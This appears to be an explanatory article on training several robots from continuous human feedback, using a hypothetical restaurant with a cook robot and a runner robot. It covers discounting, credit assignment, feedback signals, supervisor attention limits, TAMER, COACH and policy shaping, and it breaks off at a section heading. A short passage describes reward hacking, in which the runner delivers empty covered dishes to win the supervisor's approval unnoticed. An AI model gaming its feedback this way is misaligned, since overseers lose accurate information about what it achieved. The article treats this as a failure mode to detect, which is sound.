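# Training AI systems from continuous human feedback in multi-agent reinforcement learning: limits and failure modes

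## The training loop and what it is meant to teach

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for what it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores later. For some tasks, a programmer can write a rule that computes the score, such as counting the pins knocked down in a bowling game. For many others, nobody can write such a rule, but a person watching could tell good behaviour from bad. Training from human feedback uses that person's judgements instead. Continuous human feedback means that the person keeps giving judgements while the program is still acting and learning. The training is also multi-agent when several programs learn at once in a shared situation.

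Few studies combine live human feedback with multi-agent learning. Mattson (2026), in the thesis summary *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that research on learning from people's demonstrations, corrections and preferences has mostly dealt with one agent at a time. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of either live people teaching a single learner or several learners training without human feedback.

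### A kitchen with two robots

In a hypothetical restaurant, a cook robot prepares dishes and sets them on a counter, and a runner robot carries them to the tables. A supervisor watches both robots and moves a slider between -1 (bad) and +1 (good). The training software reads the slider every half-second. The supervisor wants diners to get the right food while it is hot.

Each robot is an agent, a program that observes a situation, acts, and adjusts its behaviour from feedback. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. For example, when a full plate stands on the counter, a robot's policy might be to pick it up one time in three and otherwise wait. The reward is the number the agent receives at a step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, so a step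 that earns nothing can still be good if it leads to rewards later.

Most systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number γ from 0 to 1. The agent then learns to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a study of live human feedback, set γ at 0.99. With two steps a second, approval that arrives ten seconds from now would count for 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82 of its face value. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, used 0.75. In the half-second kitchen that would leave 0.003 of the same approval, and the runner would have almost no reason to start a ten-second trip for the sake of a nod at the end. (Their steps were whole actions, such as picking up an egg, so 0.75 reached further for them than it would here.)

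An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in that situation. Suppose that picking up the plate leads to a discounted total of 5 and waiting leads to 3.5. A runner that picks up the plate one time in three and otherwise waits averages 4, so picking up has an advantage of +1 and waiting has an advantage of -0.5. Waiting has a negative advantage even though its total is positive, and a person who pushes the slider down when the runner waits may mean that it could have done better.

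With two robots, the standard description is a Markov game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 overview of theory and algorithms, defines one by a set of agents, the possible states of their shared situation, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state given all the agents' actions, a reward for each agent, and a discount factor. The agents may have separate rewards or a common one. Their policies together form the joint policy, and each agent's total reward depends on all of it. If the cook learns to plate dishes faster, the runner's once sensible habit of waiting by the tables becomes wasteful, even though the runner has not changed.

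### Once round the loop

The cook puts a bowl of soup on the counter. The runner takes it and turns towards the wrong table. The supervisor notices, decides, and drags the slider from 0.3 to -0.6.

By then a second or two has passed and the software has taken two to four more readings, so it has to work out which moment the -0.6 refers to. Zhang and colleagues shifted all feedback back by a fixed delay of two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games, which they chose by trying the system themselves. Working out which moment, action or agent a judgement refers to is called credit assignment. In the kitchen, the software also has to work out which robot the feedback refers to, because the supervisor has one slider for two robots.

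Next the software turns the reading into something an agent can learn from. In *GUIDE*, the software used the reading as a reward and added it to any reward the game gave at that step. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions with higher expected total reward more likely. The runner behaves a little differently, and the supervisor judges the new behaviour.

Because of this last step, the judgements depend on the current policies, which depend on earlier judgements. For example, if the supervisor has never seen the runner carry two bowls at once, they have not judged that behaviour.

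A rater (anyone whose judgements go into training) can't hold a slider indefinitely, so many systems also train a reward model, which predicts the rater's judgements and takes over when the rater leaves. In *GUIDE*, fifty adults with no prior knowledge of the tasks or algorithms gave live feedback, each teaching one learner at a time for ten minutes. A reward model fitted to that person's feedback then replaced them for another ten minutes. In the two maze games, these agents had success rates up to 30 percent higher than agents trained by the same kind of algorithm without human feedback; in bowling the difference was slight. The maze games also rewarded the agents directly, with +10 for reaching the target and -1 for every step. So the study is good evidence that untrained people can speed up the learning of a goal the game already scores, but weaker evidence that they can teach a goal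 nobody has written down, as the kitchen supervisor has to do.

### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

Researchers use the word "multi-agent", or phrases close to it, for situations that have little in common.

"Multi-agent" can mean that there are several learners, like the cook and the runner. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. It starts from a fixed dataset of judgements about which of two stretches of joint behaviour is better, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same problem when some of the data are corrupt. Neither paper has a person giving feedback while the agents learn. *GUIDE* describes one of its maze games, hide-and-seek, as a multi-agent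 task, but only the seeker learned, while the hider followed a fixed script.

A setup can also have several raters and a single learner. In an experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), two people trained one simulated runner with an animal-like body by stating preferences during an interactive training run. One was told to prefer speed and the other to prefer calm, low-effort motion. The system learned a set of policies that traded the two off. The result shows that the method can work with human input, but it is weak evidence of how outsiders would rate, because both raters were among the paper's authors.

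In the remaining meaning, the human supervisor is also an agent in the game, and the machine has to infer the goal from what the supervisor does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea its standard form, a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive identical rewards. The reward depends on θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a range of possible values and narrows it by watching the human. The robot's objective is the human's reward from the start, but it doesn't know what that reward is. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so a robot that sees someone make coffee each morning should not start trying to get coffee for itself.

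Their worked example shows why this changes how a person should behave. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1-θ)q to the human. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. A human who maximises immediate value makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 at first therefore gains 4.1 later. Starting with one of each is better whenever 1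 + 50 is more than both 92(1-θ) and 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An "expert" who ignores the watching robot would choose one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The best way to do a task can differ from the best way to teach it, and a machine that assumes it is watching someone simply do the task will misread a demonstration meant to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated humans, one robot on a grid, and 500 randomly drawn goals. Demonstrations chosen to inform the robot left it closer to the best achievable reward than expert demonstrations did. The theory assumes that the human has a single, fixed goal and knows what it is. The optimal solution also requires the human and robot to have coordinated perfectly beforehand, which the researchers concede is infeasible in practice. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018),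 in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally, again in games solved by computer.

Real people seem to teach rather than just score, though. The best early evidence comes from a simulated kitchen in which Thomaz and Breazeal had 18 participants train a single agent, in real time, to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between -1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants used them as hints at least once. They rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf that the agent had not yet touched, apparently to get the agent to pick it up. Most participants also gave more praise than criticism, even early on,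 when the agent was performing badly.

The learning algorithm treated every message as an ordinary reward, even when the participant meant it as a hint. *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's short account of the project, reports that all but one participant still taught the agent the task, so a partly misread signal can be enough to teach one agent a small task. But a +0.8 from the kitchen supervisor could mean "that was good", "yes, that plate next" or "keep trying", and the ordinary training loop treats it as the first. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would treat the slider movement as evidence about what the supervisor wants. This seems closer to what people are doing, but it requires a believable model of how they give feedback.

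### Live feedback and batches of comparisons

Most readers will know human feedback from chatbots, but annotators don't usually watch a chatbot as it learns. Instead, developers collect a model's answers to a set of prompts, and paid annotators say which answer to each prompt they prefer. A judgement that one answer, or one stretch of behaviour, is better than another is called a preference comparison. The developers fit a reward model to a batch of these comparisons and then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model.

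The fitting usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives clip A a score of a and clip B a score of b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

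Annotators working on a batch can replay a clip or take a break, and a developer can give the same pair of clips to five of them. The kitchen supervisor sees the behaviour once, at full speed, and rates it on a scale without seeing an alternative. But the supervisor's judgement reaches the agents while they are still carrying out that behaviour, whereas a batch may show behaviour that the policy has since dropped. In *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024) similarly distinguish instructions that people supply beforehand from feedback they can give at any step.

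One kind of data can be converted into the other to some extent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) cut the recorded slider readings of the fifty *GUIDE* participants into windows of ten readings (five seconds) and compared every pair of readings within each window, which yields 45 comparisons per window. They kept the windows short because raters' standards appeared to change during a session, so wandering could earn approval early on and disapproval later. There was still only one learner, and the new reward models were used after the participants had left.

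The live approach is older than the batch approach. Thomaz and Breazeal's cake-baking study dates from 2005, and TAMER, a method that learns to predict a person's immediate ratings, followed in 2009. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons of short clips, and OpenAI later applied the batch method to language models, including InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Studies of live training stayed small. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out that most studies before *GUIDE* had fewer than ten raters, who were often the designers. Theoretical work on comparisons for several learners was sparse until 2024.

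### What the supervisor wants and what the slider records

The supervisor wants hot food on the right tables, but the slider records only one person's judgement, formed in a second or two, of whatever behaviour that person happened to see. The supervisor may have been watching the runner when the cook left the fish out of the soup. A runner moving briskly with a covered dish looks the same whether the dish is right or wrong, so the supervisor gives +0.7 either way. The learning algorithm gets no information from the diners. It makes whatever behaviour came before high readings more likely, including brisk walking.

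Some of the distance between the two is accident. Rater noise means errors that vary from one judgement or rater to the next and cancel out on average. Rater bias means errors that lean the same way each time and do not cancel out. If a reading is typically off by 0.4 in a random direction, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by only 0.04. If the supervisor gives every fast-moving robot 0.2 too much, then a thousand readings later the figure is still 0.2 too high, and because the error attaches to speed it can change which policy comes out ahead. (The word "independent" carries a lot of weight in that sum. A hundred slider readings are fifty seconds of one person in one mood.)

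Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure, as the runner would if it learned to hurry past the supervisor with empty dishes. More slider readings from the same spot would not expose this, because the runner has learned to raise those readings. Exposing it requires an outcome measure, which checks what happened in the task independently of the feedback used in training. In a maze game, the software can automatically record whether the agent reached the treasure. In the kitchen, someone has to go to the tables, lift the lids and count the full dishes.

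## Choosing the feedback signal and how much one person can judge

The designer gave the kitchen supervisor a slider, but could have provided two buttons, a score sheet to fill in at closing time, a microphone, or a way to take over a robot and show it what to do. The choice affects how much the supervisor can tell the robots, how tiring the work is, and how easily the software can identify which robot a judgement is about.

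### Seven signals

Suppose the cook puts soup on the counter while the runner is still at a far table, and the soup is cold by the time the runner returns. The supervisor could respond in any of these ways.

| Signal | What it conveys | Cost to the person | Use while the robots work | What stays unclear with two robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad buttons | Approval or disapproval of something recent | One press | Yes | Which robot and which moment |
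| Continuous slider | Direction and strength of approval | Constant attention | Yes | Which robot, and whether a still slider means a steady opinion or a distracted supervisor |
| End-of-episode score | How well the whole episode went | One decision, after watching everything | Only between episodes | Which robot earned the score, and when |
| Preference comparison | Which of two clips is better | Watching both clips | Poor, because it needs replays | Which robot made the difference |
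| Spoken or written comment | Reasons, rules and names | Finding the words | Speech yes, writing mostly afterwards | Little, if the comment names a robot |
| Correction | A better action | Knowing the right action and entering it | Yes, if the robot can take one mid-task | Whether the other robot should have changed instead |
| Traces of use (edits, repeated requests) | What people did about the result | No extra effort | Arrives late and unprompted | Which robot caused the problem, or whether there was one |

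A designer can make the buttons and the slider less ambiguous by having the supervisor click on a robot before rating it, much as Thomaz and Breazeal's participants clicked on objects. Each rating then requires an extra action. Clicking also doesn't resolve the soup example, where the cook was early, the runner was late, and either could have prevented the problem.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and proposes nine dimensions for classifying feedback and seven measures of its quality. Its framework describes one agent at a time, so no dimension records which of several agents a judgement is about. Some of the dimensions still matter a good deal when choosing a signal.

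A judgement can stand alone, as a slider reading does, or compare two things. A comparison supplies its own reference point, so Metz, Lindner and colleagues expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent kind of feedback, though they argue this from how the task works and did not test it. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a score on a five-level scale can carry up to 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) if the rater uses all five levels and applies them consistently.

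Another choice is how much behaviour a judgement covers. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) studied scores from 0 to K-1 that arrive at the end of an episode in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*. Such a score can depend on the order of events. For example, a supervisor can mark down an evening when the main courses arrived before the starters, even if each delivery looked fine by itself. Their model describes an episode by a list of numbers φ and gives each score i its own list of weights wᵢ. The probability of score i is e^(wᵢ·φ) divided by the sum of e^(wⱼ·φ) over all possible scores j.

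The algorithm estimates the weights and looks for the policy with the highest expected score. Elahi and colleagues proved that its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly halves the average shortfall per episode. The proof assumes that the algorithm is given the probability of each action leading to each next state, which would not be available for a kitchen robot. Their experiments used one agent in simulated grid worlds. They also state that such scores are easier for people to give, but did not test this.

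Maximising the expected score treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but a supervisor who reserves 0 for fires and 1 for slow service does not intend them to be equal. Metz, Lindner and colleagues also point out that a person may score a whole episode while thinking of one striking part of it. If the runner drops a tray in the last minute, the cook could lose marks despite an hour of good cooking.

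Unlike the other signals, comments and corrections can specify what to do. "Runner, wait for the cook's bell" identifies a robot and gives a rule that will still apply tomorrow. M3HF, a method for training several agents, uses written comments. But the software has to turn the words into something an agent can learn from, and much of their meaning can be lost in the process. Metz, Lindner and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reduces a remark to -1, 0 or +1 according to its tone. It might turn the remark about the bell into a -1, losing both the robot's name and the rule, in which case pressing a button would have been better for the supervisor. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi describe a system for a self-driving car that keeps more of the meaning by converting speech to text and then using a classifier to map the text to an action the car can take.

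A correction is the most specific signal, but it is also the hardest to give, because the supervisor has to know what the runner should have done and enter it while the soup is cooling. With two robots, a correction may also teach the wrong lesson. If the supervisor makes the runner wait at the counter, the runner may learn to wait, even though the better fix was for the cook to plate the soup later.

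Traces of use take no extra effort from people, so they are attractive for training products with many users. Metz, Lindner and colleagues mention an owner who cleans something again after a household robot has finished, without meaning to teach it. In the restaurant, a diner might send back the soup or ask for bread a second time, and the second request could mean either that the bread never came or that the diner liked it.

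### Reading silence

Supervisors can volunteer feedback, by pressing a button only when something catches their eye, or give it on request, by answering a prompt such as "How was that delivery?" Metz, Lindner and colleagues treat this difference as one of their nine dimensions because it affects how useful a judgement is. Volunteered feedback tends to mark very good or very bad behaviour, and it covers only what the person chose to look at. When the software chooses when to ask, the rule it uses is known.

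The number of robots one person supervises also affects how to interpret silence. If one person is watching one robot and can object at any time, silence may reasonably count as mild approval. With two robots, silence about the runner is harder to interpret, since the supervisor may have been watching the cook. Training software that scores every silent moment as "fine" would reward the runner for whatever it did while nobody was watching it.

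Prompts remove some of this ambiguity and save the person from looking for something to rate, but they also interrupt. A mixed arrangement seems sensible for the kitchen. The supervisor could object at any time, and the system could also prompt for some ratings and record which feedback was prompted.

### What happened when researchers compared and combined signals

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran the broadest comparison of feedback signals discussed here. They trained one agent at a time in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. Software, rather than people, produced all the feedback, using each environment's true reward or the behaviour of well-trained agents. It did this in batches before the new agent began to learn.

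They compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. To make the descriptions, the software grouped similar combinations of situation and action and gave each group an average reward, rather than writing sentences. This is a little like telling the runner that "fast turns with a full tray" are worth 2. For each type of feedback, they fitted a reward model and then trained an agent on it.

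Other types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models built from ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those built from descriptions. This counts against treating comparisons as the default, at least for clean, program-generated feedback.

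The study is weaker evidence about what to ask of people. Its datasets were of similar size for each type of feedback, with 10,000 clips of 50 steps or 10,000 groups, but correcting a clip would take a person longer than rating it. At the kitchen's two steps a second, just watching 10,000 such clips would take about 69 hours. The descriptions also assume that a person can put an accurate number on an abstract category of behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from real people would be difficult.

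Combining all six types of feedback had mixed results. The researchers averaged the six reward models' predictions, in one version giving more weight to the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the combination did as well as the best single type. In Walker2d, another walking task, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. The researchers' preliminary experiments suggested a few well-chosen types work better together than all six. Adding a microphone and a correction tool to the slider may therefore not produce a better-trained robot, so a designer should test whether each addition helps.

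The study also found that a reward model could track the true reward closely and still train a poor agent, as happened with Ant, a four-legged robot. In Humanoid, the reward model tracked the true reward less closely, yet agents came close to expert performance. To choose a signal, a designer therefore needs to test how an agent trained on it behaves, as well as how accurately its reward model predicts held-out ratings.

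### How many decisions one person can judge

Whatever the signal, the supervisor can judge only a limited number of decisions. Suppose that each robot makes a decision every half-second, and assume that the supervisor needs two seconds to judge one carefully, though the actual time will vary with the task and the person. One robot makes four decisions in two seconds, so the supervisor can judge 1 in 4. With two robots the share falls to 1 in 8, and with eight it falls to 1 in 32. In general, if n robots each make d decisions a second and a judgement takes t seconds, the share is 1/(n × d × t).

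The slider makes this limit hard to see. The software records 120 readings a minute, but the supervisor forms only 30 judgements in that time. The other 90 readings repeat an earlier judgement or are recorded while the slider is moving to a new one. A dataset with a reading for every decision can therefore look complete even though the supervisor never considered most of the decisions.

Robotics researchers studied a similar limit, the number of robots one person can steer, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, defined it as activity time (how long a robot keeps making useful progress after a command) divided by interaction time (how long the person spends on that robot before moving on).

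Each person was given 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and fan-out was measured as the average number that were moving. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in mazes. "Simple" robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to get round it, and "plan" robots worked out a route through the area they could sense.

| Robot | Mean fan-out, 35% obstacles | Mean fan-out, 22% obstacles | Mean fan-out, 35% obstacles, smaller display |
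|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

In another contest with faster simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot busy all the time. Fan-out was higher with more capable robots and emptier mazes, and lower when the display forced people to scroll. Because it ranged from 0.89 to 9.09, it makes little sense to quote a single number of robots per person.

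Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, because most of it happens in a person's head. They estimated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, then checked whether the result stayed the same for different robots with the same controls. In the first contest the result was about 3 for all three robot types, but it varied when fan-out was close to 1, so the formula is only approximate. They think most of the interaction time goes to choosing a robot, recalling what it was doing and planning its next move, and little goes to entering the command. If that also holds for rating, a better slider would save the kitchen supervisor very little time.

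Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a slightly different formula: fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If each robot can be left alone for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can attend to three others in the meantime, for a total of four. The two formulas agree when a robot keeps working while the person attends to it, because activity time is then neglect time plus interaction time.

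This formula gives the same answer as the attention calculation. Suppose that each learning robot can go eight seconds without a judgement and that a judgement takes two seconds. Fan-out is then 1 + 8/2, or five robots. The supervisor judges each robot once every ten seconds, and each robot makes 20 decisions in that time, so 1 decision in 20 receives a judgement.

Neither study measured how long a learning agent can go without being judged before its training suffers. In both, people steered the robots, but the robots were not learning and nobody rated them. Crandall and colleagues found that neglect time depends heavily on what a robot can do alone. In their tests with 40 students, a simulated robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of its capacity after 30 seconds without attention, while robots that needed more frequent direction had stopped or nearly stopped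 making progress. A robot may therefore need more of the supervisor's time early in training than later, so one person might be able to supervise only a smaller team at first.

Their formula also applies only to independent robots, meaning that robots can't do each other's jobs and don't depend on each other to perform well. The cook and the runner don't meet the second condition, since the runner can't deliver soup that the cook hasn't made. To judge a handover, the supervisor has to watch both of them. Eight robots form 28 pairs, and a person who looks at one robot at a time will miss most of what happens between them.

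The rate of 30 judgements a minute is an upper limit. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a group of independent robots, and their simulations suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity. Switching between robots lowers the rate further. If it adds a second to each judgement, the share for two robots falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 12.

### Making the judgements go further

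The simplest remedy is to have the supervisor judge a random sample, which leaves most decisions unjudged. The software picks a robot and a moment at random, and the supervisor rates that decision. Eight robots make 57,600 decisions in an hour, and the supervisor can judge at most 1,800 of them. If the supervisor rates them good or bad without error, 1,800 random judgements are enough to estimate the share of good decisions to within about 2 percentage points. Random sampling is much less useful for finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1 decision in 500 would occur about 115 times in that hour, and the supervisor would see about four of them.

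The software should choose which agent a person judges, because people don't divide their attention at random. When Crandall and colleagues asked 24 volunteers to manage three simulated robots at once, the workload was so high that in the harder mazes people typically ignored any robot with no target nearby. That was a good strategy for collecting targets, but a rater who did the same would give no feedback to an inactive robot, which might be inactive because it had learned to do nothing.

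The supervisor could also judge the team as a whole. Each judgement would cover all the robots, so the supervisor would still judge 1 moment in 4 however many robots there are. But this assumes a person can assess eight robots in two seconds, which seems doubtful. It also gives all eight robots a single number to learn from, so a robot that did well gets the same rating as one that got in its way. That drawback may be acceptable for the cook and the runner, whose work is shared anyway.

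An agent can instead ask for a judgement only when it is uncertain. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi describe a system by Lou and colleagues in which an agent requests human feedback only when it has conflicting estimates of how good its actions are. Metz, Lindner and colleagues describe a related approach, which is to train several reward models on the same judgements and request feedback on behaviour where their predictions differ. If all the models already give a delivery about +0.6, another rating of it will probably add little information.

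Asking selectively does not give the supervisor more time. With eight robots, the supervisor can still answer for only about 3 percent of decisions, so the robots have to ask less often than that or wait in a queue. Asking selectively is meant to make each answer more useful, but either the robot has to stop and wait for the answer, which may hold up the other robot, or the software has to replay the moment later.

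Requests may also come in bursts. When the cook changes its routine, the runner's estimates become unreliable in many situations at once, and it could send many requests while the supervisor is busy with the cook.

A more serious weakness is that an agent can be confident and wrong. Several reward models trained on the same ratings may all give a high score to a runner that quickly delivers an empty covered dish, so the runner doesn't request feedback. Keeping some random checks alongside the requests gives the supervisor a chance to discover that the dish is empty.

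Replacing the supervisor with a reward model removes the limit on the number of scores. After ten minutes of live rating, as with the slider in *GUIDE*, the model can score every decision by every robot, including all 960 that eight robots make in a minute. But at two seconds per judgement, those ten minutes give it only 300 considered judgements to learn from, even though the slider records 1,200 readings. If the supervisor spent most of that time watching the cook, the model has little basis for scoring the runner.

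## Turning live feedback into a learning signal

Suppose a full plate is on the counter, the runner picks it up, and the supervisor pushes the slider to +1. Assume for now that the software correctly attributes the +1 to the runner picking up the plate. It still needs a rule for changing the runner's policy, and the right rule depends on what the +1 means. Researchers have treated such a number as a label to predict, an advantage, evidence that the action was right, or an extra reward.

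### TAMER: predicting the judgement

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict a person's judgements and takes the action with the highest prediction. Write Ĥ(s, a) for the predicted judgement of action a in situation s. When a judgement h arrives, the software moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

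Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

Here α is the step size. (This is the simplest version. TAMER adjusts the weights of a linear model, so a judgement about one situation also changes the predictions for similar ones.)

Suppose the runner predicts feedback of 0.2 for waiting at the counter and 0.1 for picking up the plate, so it waits. The supervisor gives -1. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for waiting falls to 0.2 + 0.1 × (-1.2) = 0.08, and next time the runner picks up the plate. The agent explores because the person marks down unwanted actions until another action has the highest prediction; it never tries actions at random. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their two tasks, but note that it can fail when there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

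A TAMER agent doesn't add up the judgements it expects later. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive person has already considered an action's consequences. The supervisor approves of picking up the plate because it will then reach a table, so the agent doesn't need to work that out again. Knox and Stone also published a recipe for converting an ordinary reinforcement learner into a TAMER agent. The main steps are to set the discount factor to 0, replace the reward with the person's feedback, and skip the update when there is no feedback. They skip these updates because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied.

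This makes the agent only as far-sighted as the person. If the supervisor approves when the runner takes the nearest plate and never thinks about the order that has waited longest, the runner has no other way to learn that its choice was a mistake.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with human trainers, each training one agent at a time. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and another group of 19 trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it had enough speed to climb out. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most earlier methods had learned almost nothing by then, though some went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve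 the agent further. For the first five episodes of the car task, the agents beat a conventional learner tuned for long-run performance, but that learner then caught up.

So TAMER gave a fast start and an early ceiling. The trainers also had help. They practised first, and Knox and Stone gave the Tetris trainers advice on strategy, such as rewarding a rare good move heavily. (Whoever trained the best Tetris player could choose between vodka and dinner.)

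*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the images on a game screen. Nine people each spent 15 minutes giving live feedback to an agent learning to play the Atari game Bowling. They gave roughly one judgement every 25 steps, so the software stored the judgements and retrained on them every ten steps. It also started with a network that could already compress the screen into 100 numbers, which left much less to learn from the human feedback.

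After seven minutes, the average agent outscored the average trainer. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER, with nine trainers and the same images, did not learn a useful policy. The agents' scores are good evidence that people can train an agent to play better than they can, at least in a game where they can soon tell from the falling pins whether a throw was good.

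### COACH: a judgement relative to current behaviour

Suppose the runner now picks up the plate almost every time, and the supervisor no longer bothers to praise it. A TAMER agent learns nothing from that silence, but if the supervisor gives a lukewarm +0.1 instead of +1, TAMER lowers its prediction for an action that is still right. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the judgement as an estimate of the action's advantage instead. An action the agent already takes nearly every time can't be much better than what it does on average, so faint praise is what one should expect. (How far real raters behave like this is a matter for the section on errors and drift.)

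Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, restate the direction of the COACH update, which with a step size α gives:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

The policy's adjustable numbers are θ, the feedback is f, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the log of that probability fastest. Approval moves θ in that direction, and disapproval moves it the opposite way.

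For the runner that picks up a plate one time in three and otherwise waits, let θ be a single number, the log odds of picking up. The gradient is 1 - 1/3 = 2/3 for picking up and -1/3 for waiting. With a step size of 0.3, a +1 for picking up adds 0.2 to θ and raises the chance of picking up from 33 to 38 percent. A -1 for waiting adds 0.1 and raises the chance from 33 to 36 percent. Once the runner picks up the plate 95 percent of the time, another +1 adds only 0.015, so further praise for an established habit has little effect.

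COACH also copes well with a supervisor who praises every action equally, say with +0.2. If the runner picks up the plate one time in three, the gradient is 2/3 for picking it up and -1/3 for waiting. The resulting updates cancel on average, so the praise doesn't favor either action.

Arumugam and colleagues built Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, and tested it in Minecraft. Two of the paper's authors served as live trainers, and only one agent learned at a time. The agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room or patrol the room's edge clockwise. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 judgements. A Deep TAMER agent also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH usually corrected its lapses after a few updates.

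This is weak evidence that the advantage reading is better, because the trainers knew the algorithms and had tuned the settings informally. The implementation also departed from the theory, which requires random sampling of actions. Arumugam and colleagues made the agent always take its most probable action, because people found it hard to judge an agent whose actions varied at random. The cancellation in the example of the generous supervisor also requires random sampling.

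### Policy shaping: evidence that the action was right

The supervisor might also simply be mistaken. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treated feedback as direct labels on the agent's choices, in a Bayesian method they called Advise. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let D be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a given situation. If the labels are independent and the agent starts with no opinion, the probability that the action is right is:

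C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8 and two net approvals, the probability that the action is right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each disapproval divides them by 4, so five approvals and three disapprovals also give 0.94. If C is 0.6, two net approvals give only 0.69. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 0.5 however many arrive.

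Unlike the updates for TAMER and COACH, this rule accounts for the supervisor's reliability. But it ignores the strength of an opinion, treating +0.1 and +1 as the same approval. It also assumes that labels are independent, which repeated readings of a slider are not. If the supervisor makes one "good" judgement and the software counts four readings of it as separate labels, the rule gives a probability of 0.996 when it should give 0.8. Griffith and colleagues were mainly exploring the theoretical limits of the approach, and a kitchen designer would still have to estimate C for the person holding the slider.

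*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a paper on teaching agents by verbal instruction, describes a general shift from using a person's critique as a reward to using it as information about the policy, which researchers later found more efficient.

### GUIDE: adding the judgement to the reward

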